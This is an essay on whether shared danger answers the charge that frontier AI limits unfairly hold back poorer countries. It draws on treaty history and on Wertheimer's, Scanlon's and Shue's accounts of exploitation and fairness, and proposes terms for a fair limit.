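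In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. A few were rich, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, but most were in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did almost all the allies they protect.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the best evidence that a shared danger can lead poorer countries to want limits. Nobody paid them to support the ban, and some did so despite pressure from powerful governments. However, the limits fell almost entirely on other countries, because nearly all the supporters had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban or given up a warhead because of it.

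The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a harder test, because poorer countries had to give something up to join. It let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons and barred all other members from getting them. In return, members promised help with peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament. Nearly every developing country accepted, which suggests that governments will sometimes agree to openly unequal limits in return for safety and access to the useful side of a technology. The evidence is weaker because most of these countries had no realistic prospect of building a bomb.

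India did have that prospect, and it refused to sign. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" after India's 1998 tests. India faced as much danger from nuclear war as almost any country, but it objected to rules that froze the existing ranking. It has long said it would support disarmament if the same rules applied to everyone. India also held out against the ozone treaty and the strictest climate proposals. This record gives reason to doubt that danger alone would persuade it to accept frontier limits.

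### How AI differs

| | Ozone | Climate | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did poorer governments accept the danger as real? | Yes, including China | Yes | Yes |
| Who asked for limits? | Mostly rich countries | Small island states most strongly, and some rich countries | Mostly non-nuclear countries of the Global South |
| Whom did the limits bind? | Everyone, with ten extra years for developing countries | Everyone in principle, but each country chooses its own target | For the ban, nuclear-armed states, which refused to join |
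| What did anyone pay? | About $6.2 billion in fund budgets by 2026 | Larger sums for climate projects, but only $817 million in pledges to the damage fund | Nothing for supporting the ban |

The governments in these cases mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should accept limits. With AI, they don't yet agree about the danger. In London in 1990, delegates generally accepted that the data left no doubt about the threat to the ozone layer. Nobody has comparable measurements of the chance that people will lose control of AI. Countries have supported a ban on nuclear weapons without agreeing on the chance of nuclear war, which nobody knows, but nobody doubted that the bombs worked.

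Nuclear diplomats could also point to Hiroshima, ozone negotiators to the hole over Antarctica, and island leaders to cyclones and flooded villages. AI has not caused a catastrophe so far. The attack on Hugging Face worried Amodei, but it did little damage, and a finance minister in Lusaka may never have heard of it. The danger of an AI-assisted pandemic is easier to explain because people remember Covid-19.

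The biggest difference between AI and earlier shared dangers may be how much people stand to gain from the technology. CFCs were fairly easy to replace, and households didn't care which gas was in their refrigerators. Very few countries expected to benefit from having nuclear weapons. Fossil fuels are a closer comparison because poorer countries needed cheap energy to grow, and limits have worked least well on climate.

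Like CFC production, frontier AI is a narrow industry, the kind against which Barrett thinks trade bans work best. Only a few companies make frontier models or the chips they run on. But compensation would be harder to calculate. The ozone fund could pay a factory the difference in cost between two chemicals, whereas nobody would know what a better AI model delayed by a limit would have been worth.

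The possible sums are also much larger. In the IMF's high-adoption scenario, a one-year delay to all the gains from AI would cost sub-Saharan Africa roughly $8 billion a year, more than the ozone fund's total budget for the whole developing world over 36 years. A pause at the frontier would cost less, but negotiators would have to agree on how much less before they could decide what to pay.

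## Whether an interest in limits answers the charge of unfairness

Even if we knew how much Ghana would lose from a pause, we would still have to decide whether it should bear that loss. The shared-danger reply concludes that the ladder-pulling charge fails because late-developing countries have their own reasons to want limits. Whether that follows depends on what the critic objects to: the incumbents' motives, the effect of the limits, or the fairness of their terms.

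### Motives and effects

The reply answers the complaint about effect if the reply's premises are true. If Ghanaians are better off with limits than without, it is wrong to say that limits harm them. A critic could still argue that other limits would have been better, but that is a complaint about terms.

People can have an interest in limits and still fairly complain about the motives of those who propose them. Suppose a baker reports a gas leak at the bakery next door because she wants her competitor closed for a week. Her motive is bad even though her competitor has every reason to want the leak fixed. But her motive would be a bad reason for the competitor to leave the leak unfixed.

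The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds a general version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he thinks intentions don't directly determine whether an act is permissible. If a dying patient asks for the only drug that will relieve her pain, and the drug will also kill her, the doctor may give it to her whatever he hopes to achieve. For Scanlon, intentions matter mainly because they help predict how someone will act.

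Motives matter because they help predict what a company will do. If the baker also decided when the shop next door could reopen, her neighbor would be right to worry. An AI company that wants limits mainly to hold off competitors will probably favor rules that are expensive for newcomers, and will find reasons to keep them after the danger has passed. Suspicion about motives therefore gives Ghana good reason to check the terms closely and to want someone other than the company to decide when the limit ends, but it is a poor reason to refuse a limit that would protect the country.

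Outsiders have had to guess at such motives before. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, an essay about access controls, describes how the Reagan administration spent years debating whether India could buy an American supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons program and close ties to the Soviet Union, and the Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered machine. The essay says such worries can be legitimate, but that national security is also a convenient cover for protectionism. It recommends auditing whether the controls achieve their stated purpose, and outsiders could audit frontier limits in the same way.

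### Deals that help people and still wrong them

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who wrote *Exploitation* (1996), used the term mutually advantageous exploitation for deals that help someone while taking unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who meets someone selling a bottle of water for $1,000. The hiker should buy it, and both end up better off than if they had never met, but most of us still think the seller behaves badly.

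Whether the seller harms the hiker depends on what the deal is compared with. She is better off than with no deal, because she survives, but nearly $1,000 worse off than with a fair one. The shared-danger reply compares frontier limits only with no limits, not with fair ones. If its premises are right, Ghana is better off with the limits than without them, just as the hiker was right to buy the water.

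It is surprisingly hard to explain what makes the price unfair. The seller's share of the gains doesn't explain it, because if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9 percent of the gains from the trade. Her large share doesn't make the price fair either. The people in the greatest danger always gain the most from a rescue, so by this measure nobody could ever overcharge them. Similarly, Malawi might gain more safety per person from a bargain over AI than California does, since a pandemic would probably kill a larger share of its people. An incumbent couldn't use that larger gain to show that the bargain was fair to Malawi.

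Wertheimer suggests that a fair price is what people would pay in a competitive market where neither side took advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. John Locke similarly thought in 1661 that if anchors normally sell for £100, it is unjust to charge £5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress. Frontier limits have no market price, because Malawi has no other set of incumbents to deal with. But one can still ask whether Malawi would accept the terms if several coalitions, all equally able to make AI safe, were competing for its signature.

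Some philosophers defend the seller with the nonworseness claim. They argue that the seller had a right to walk past, which would have left the hiker worse off, so selling her the water can't be worse than leaving her there. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* points out that most people who write about exploitation, including Wertheimer, doubt this. Incumbents couldn't use the claim even if it were true, because it applies only to someone who has a right not to deal at all. If frontier AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, his company is more like a seller who drove the hiker into the desert, and it has no right to go on endangering Malawians without limits.

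Unfair terms do not necessarily mean that Ghana should refuse them. Banning a bad bargain can leave a vulnerable person with something worse, and a government might reasonably sign an agreement while complaining about its terms.

### Terms that nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon's theory of wrongness gives another way to judge the terms. Roughly, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. You can't reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else more heavily than the principle burdens you. Scanlon compares burdens one person at a time, so many people's small losses can't add up to outweigh one person's large loss.

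The theory is about people, so it makes more sense to apply it to a farmer near Lilongwe and an engineer in San Francisco than to Malawi and the United States. The farmer can't reasonably reject all frontier limits because they delay a better variety of maize by a year, if other people would otherwise face a serious chance of dying. (How to count a small chance of death is a hard problem for the theory.) But she can reasonably reject terms that leave her to bear the loss from the delay, if the engineer's company could compensate her without making anyone less safe.

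She can also object to arbitrary exemptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that will survive as long as 90 percent of people stay off it. If the rules let a privileged racial minority walk on the grass, everyone else can object, even if they would prefer that nobody walked on it. Similarly, a treaty might let companies keep systems above the cap if they had trained them before the treaty took effect. The extra danger might be small, but a company in Bangalore could fairly ask why the exemption should go to the companies that got there first.

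### Two towns and a dam

Suppose the upper of two towns on a river builds a dam and sells the electricity. Engineers find a fault that gives the dam a 2 percent chance of bursting each year, and a flood would do $500 million of damage to the lower town. The upper town proposes rules requiring it to keep the reservoir lower and admit inspectors, which would cut the annual chance to 0.5 percent.

The same rules would ban new dams forever, including one the lower town had planned that would have earned it $3 million a year. The ban isn't just a pretext, because a second dam with the same fault would endanger villages farther down the river.

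The rules would reduce the lower town's expected flood damage from $10 million to $2.5 million a year. Even after forgoing $3 million a year from the dam it can't build, the town would be $4.5 million a year better off, so it has its own reasons to accept the rules. Yet it would be bizarre for the upper town's mayor to conclude that the lower town has nothing to complain about.

The mayor's calculation starts from a danger that the upper town created. If the dam had been twice as likely to burst, the same rules would have left the lower town $14.5 million a year better off. The offer would look more than three times as generous because the upper town had been more reckless. An argument that gets stronger as the incumbents create more danger can't fully answer a complaint about them.

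The lower town can compare each offer with a river that has no faulty dam on it:

| Terms | Lower town's yearly loss |
|---|---|
| No rules | $10 million |
| Rules and ban, no payment | $5.5 million |
| Rules and ban, upper town pays $3 million | $2.5 million |
| Rules and ban, upper town pays $5.5 million | None |

A payment of $3 million would cover the cost of the ban, much as a side payment could bring Brazil into a treaty. But it would leave people in the lower town with a 1-in-200 chance of a flood each year for the sake of someone else's electricity. A payment can therefore be enough to secure agreement without being enough to make the arrangement fair.

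It also matters who created the danger. Suppose the threat comes from a lake formed by a melting glacier above both towns, rather than from a dam. The upper town owns the only pumps and offers to drain the lake if the lower town gives up its plans. The philosopher Hillel Steiner would say this isn't exploitation unless an earlier injustice gave the upper town its advantage. Wertheimer and others think the terms can be unfair whatever caused the emergency. Either way, the lower town has a weaker claim than it had with the dam, because it can ask for a fair price for the pumping but not compensation for the lake.

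AI combines the two cases. If people lost control of an AI system, its developers would have created the danger. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, most of the blame would belong to the terrorist and some to the company that released the model, but none to Malawi.

An end date would make the ban much cheaper. At a discount rate of 5 percent, losing $3 million a year is equivalent to losing $60 million today if the loss is permanent, and about $23 million if it lasts ten years. A permanent ban also settles for good who sells electricity on the river. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposed limits as evolving, so they are closer to the temporary ban. But the lower town would be unwise to let the upper town decide when dams had become safe.

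The analogy understates what the incumbents could lose. The upper town keeps its dam and loses only some water, whereas a strict cap could cost OpenAI and Anthropic much of what they hoped to earn. The analogy also fits most late-developing countries poorly, because they couldn't build frontier AI even if the rules allowed it. India perhaps could, but Bordoloi (2026) argues in *The AI Peace Race* that it needn't build its own foundation model if it can work out which tools such models should power. A bar on building might then cost India little money. Indians could still resent a rule that reserved an industry for other countries, and disrespect is a reason to object under Scanlon's theory.

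### Cleaning up the mess

Similar questions came up over ozone and the climate. In 1999 the philosopher Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality*, defended three principles that he thought people could accept without agreeing on a theory of justice:

- People who gain by imposing costs on others without their consent should later bear extra burdens, at least until they have cancelled the unfair advantage.
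- When everyone has to contribute to a common effort, those who have the most should normally contribute the most.
- When some people have too little for a decent life and others have far more than enough, it is unfair not to guarantee everyone an adequate minimum.

Shue concluded from each of them that wealthy industrial countries should bear the initial costs of dealing with ozone loss and global warming. As governments prepared for the Paris climate talks, Shue again criticized people who treated fairness as a side issue (*Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably*, 2015).

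The principle about imposing costs is the rule that you clean up your own mess. Rich countries have replied that nobody knew about the harm when they industrialized, and that people today aren't responsible for what their great-grandparents did. Shue answers that holding someone responsible for damage is different from punishing them for it, and that people in rich countries still benefit from that industrialization. AI companies can't easily make either excuse, because their chief executives warn about the danger themselves and the people creating it are the ones who stand to profit.

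Rich countries also argue that poor countries benefited from industrialization, an excuse that works better for AI. Shue replies that poor countries mostly had to pay for the benefits of industry, but students in Lagos can use chatbots for free, and anyone can download an open-weight model without paying its developer. Rich countries had also already damaged the atmosphere, while AI companies have mostly exposed people to a risk of catastrophe that may never happen. Imposing that risk can be wrong even if no one is hurt, as drunk driving is, but it is much harder to justify how much is owed for a risk than for damage already done.

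Shue illustrates ability to pay with three people who have incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 and each contribute a third. The richest pays ten times as much as the poorest, but the poorest is left with $600 and dies if it takes $750 a year to stay alive. A frontier limit that cost every country 1 percent of its income would be unfair for the same reason, because some Malawians would have fewer meals while some Norwegians would take cheaper holidays.

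Shue compares asking people below the minimum for help to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and repair your leaking roof, without promising to feed him. The starving may still have to cooperate, but Shue thinks they shouldn't bear even the costs of their own cooperation. Malawi, for example, could pass whatever laws a treaty required, while incumbents paid for its inspectors and compensated it for delayed medicines.

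An AI catastrophe could devastate rich and poor countries alike. Shue accepted that poor countries might eventually benefit from stopping global warming, but thought that hunger and dirty water were more urgent for them. If dangerous AI could be five years away, it is less obvious that those problems are more urgent than preventing a catastrophe. That may give poor countries a reason to help limit AI, but not a reason to pay for the limits.

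The principles also give less consistent results for AI than Shue thought they did for ozone. China has helped to create the danger but has a much lower average income than the United States, so it owes a lot by one principle and less by another. Norway is very rich but builds no frontier AI, so it owes little by the first principle and a lot by the second.

### The incumbents' replies

Incumbents can say that there isn't time to negotiate with every government. Small groups usually agree faster than large ones, and dangerous systems could arrive before 190 governments reached a deal. Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, accepts that this argument has some merit but warns that early agreements can lock in features that put other countries off. Her examples are the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement.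 Rich countries led both, and both seem to have faltered because the countries left out distrusted them.

An emergency can justify acting before anyone has worked out who should pay. If you break into a stranger's boathouse to save someone from drowning, nobody will mind that you didn't ask first, but you still owe the stranger for the broken door.

Incumbents can also say that a single rule for everyone is the fairest option. Shue's three contributors are one reason to doubt this. Another is the philosopher Aaron James's argument, described in The Cairo Review, that strict global rules on patents and copyright can be fair among rich countries but unfair to developing ones, which miss out on their share of the gains. The fairness of frontier limits depends heavily on the rule chosen. A common ceiling could help India catch up, but requiring every developer to spend $50 million a year on inspections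 would barely affect OpenAI and would force a start-up in Bangalore to close.

The incumbents have a stronger argument when they say that exempting anyone is dangerous. Ozone negotiators could give developing countries ten extra years because a few more refrigerators did only a little more damage, but ten years of unrestricted frontier training in one country could defeat the purpose of a cap. Adan similarly argues that if one country fails to stop people publishing dangerous software for designing biological molecules, there could be consequences everywhere.

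Fairness therefore can't mean exempting India from the cap. But India can obey the same cap as everyone else without paying an equal share of the costs or letting the US government decide when the cap ends.

### Who decides what is good for Malawi

It is somewhat awkward for people in San Francisco to explain Malawi's interests to Malawians. Critics might call it paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. Telling a government about a danger isn't paternalistic, and neither is stopping it from endangering other people. Incumbents could honestly say that they want limits on Indian AI partly to protect Californians. The shared-danger reply invites the paternalism objection because it appeals only to what is good for Indians.

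Some people defend a softer kind of paternalism, in which you interfere because someone lacks information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this could apply to exploitation, since people may know enough to accept a deal only when it is better than nothing, but not know that they could get a better one. A government with few officials who follow AI could easily be in that position. That is a reason to help it bargain, perhaps by paying for advisers whom the incumbents don't choose, rather than hurry it into signing.

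Outsiders who speak for poorer countries often focus on risk and money. Bostrom argues that the worse off should want superintelligence sooner, and Shue imagines what poor states could reasonably say to rich ones. Adan writes about who gets a say, but she is addressing policymakers in developed countries. So most of her reasons for including other countries are benefits to developed ones, such as firmer commitments and fewer rival coalitions. Her last reason is that countries deserve a say in rules that will affect them.

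African and Indian leaders and commentators have often put influence and access first. allAfrica's *Ramaphosa Urges Caution On AI Advancements, Echoing Developers* (2026) reports that at the BRICS summit in September 2026, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa asked the group to set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. He took no position on a cap, but such a mechanism would let South Africa assess how dangerous AI is without relying on Anthropic's account.

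Other concerns are more practical. Adegoke (2026), in *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa*, reports that the lack of African languages in large language models has become a major worry for the continent's policymakers and technology leaders. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown. Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke, in Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), describe AI as an arena in which African states negotiate their position in an unequal world. A few articles can't represent the views of nearly three billion people, but the difference in emphasis is noticeable.

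Mithun MK's column in The Pioneer, an Indian newspaper, comes closest to combining the shared-danger reply with the complaint about fairness. It appeared on September 14, just after the summit. Mithun MK thinks that no government should base policy on one researcher's forecast of extinction, but that repeated failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are reason enough to act. The column proposes capability thresholds that would trigger more testing or a temporary halt, so that governments needn't argue about when AI has become "general". It also criticizes India's government for never arguing publicly that some progress may need to slow.

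Mithun MK thinks that countries outside the frontier laboratories deserve a say before they absorb the disruption, and also shares the critics' worry that a pause without wider access would freeze today's ranking. These views are consistent, so having your own reasons to want limits is not enough to defeat the charge of unfairness.

### Terms for a fair limit

Incumbents could answer most of the complaint without exempting anyone from the cap. They could start by accepting heavier duties than everyone else. They would pay for inspections in every country, give up any privileges for systems they had already trained, and wait as long as their customers before using a new model themselves. This would cost them money and slow them down, and the wait would also delay safety research that needed the new model. A lower cap for incumbents would reduce safety more, because a less careful company could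 then take the lead.

A review date would reassure countries that the limit wasn't permanent. But if the limit lapsed after three years unless members renewed it, developers might stockpile chips and start an enormous training run the day it ended. And if members couldn't agree on renewal, the protection would disappear however dangerous AI had become. Automatic renewal would prevent this, but it could easily make the limit permanent in practice. A compromise would be to keep the limit in force and increase the incumbents' payments at each renewal. That would give incumbents a reason to finish the safety work quickly, but it would also tempt them to declare it finished too early.

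Sharing the gains, for instance through the public computing that Mithun MK wants, would reduce the incumbents' revenue but have fairly little effect on safety, provided that the shared models were below the cap and had working safeguards. Large computing centers would need inspectors, since somebody could use them to train a model above the cap. Downloadable models are riskier, because nobody can recall them if they turn out to be more dangerous than they looked.

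Late-developing countries would also need a vote, perhaps on a committee like the ozone fund's, where they have half the seats. Such a committee might take months to tighten a limit after a discovery had made it too loose. Members could avoid most of that delay by letting incumbents tighten the rules immediately, with each change lapsing after six months unless the committee approved it. But votes can also weaken limits. If countries impatient for growth won, incumbents would have to accept more danger than they wanted or admit that the vote was only for show.

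Governments might also vote for things that their citizens don't want. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) would give the decision to a citizens' assembly that represented humanity's diversity and was independent of governments and laboratories. If its membership matched the world's population, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 190 Africans, 180 Indians and 40 Americans. Bringing the members together and explaining the subject to them would take time, and the American and Chinese governments would still have to agree to carry out the assembly's decision.
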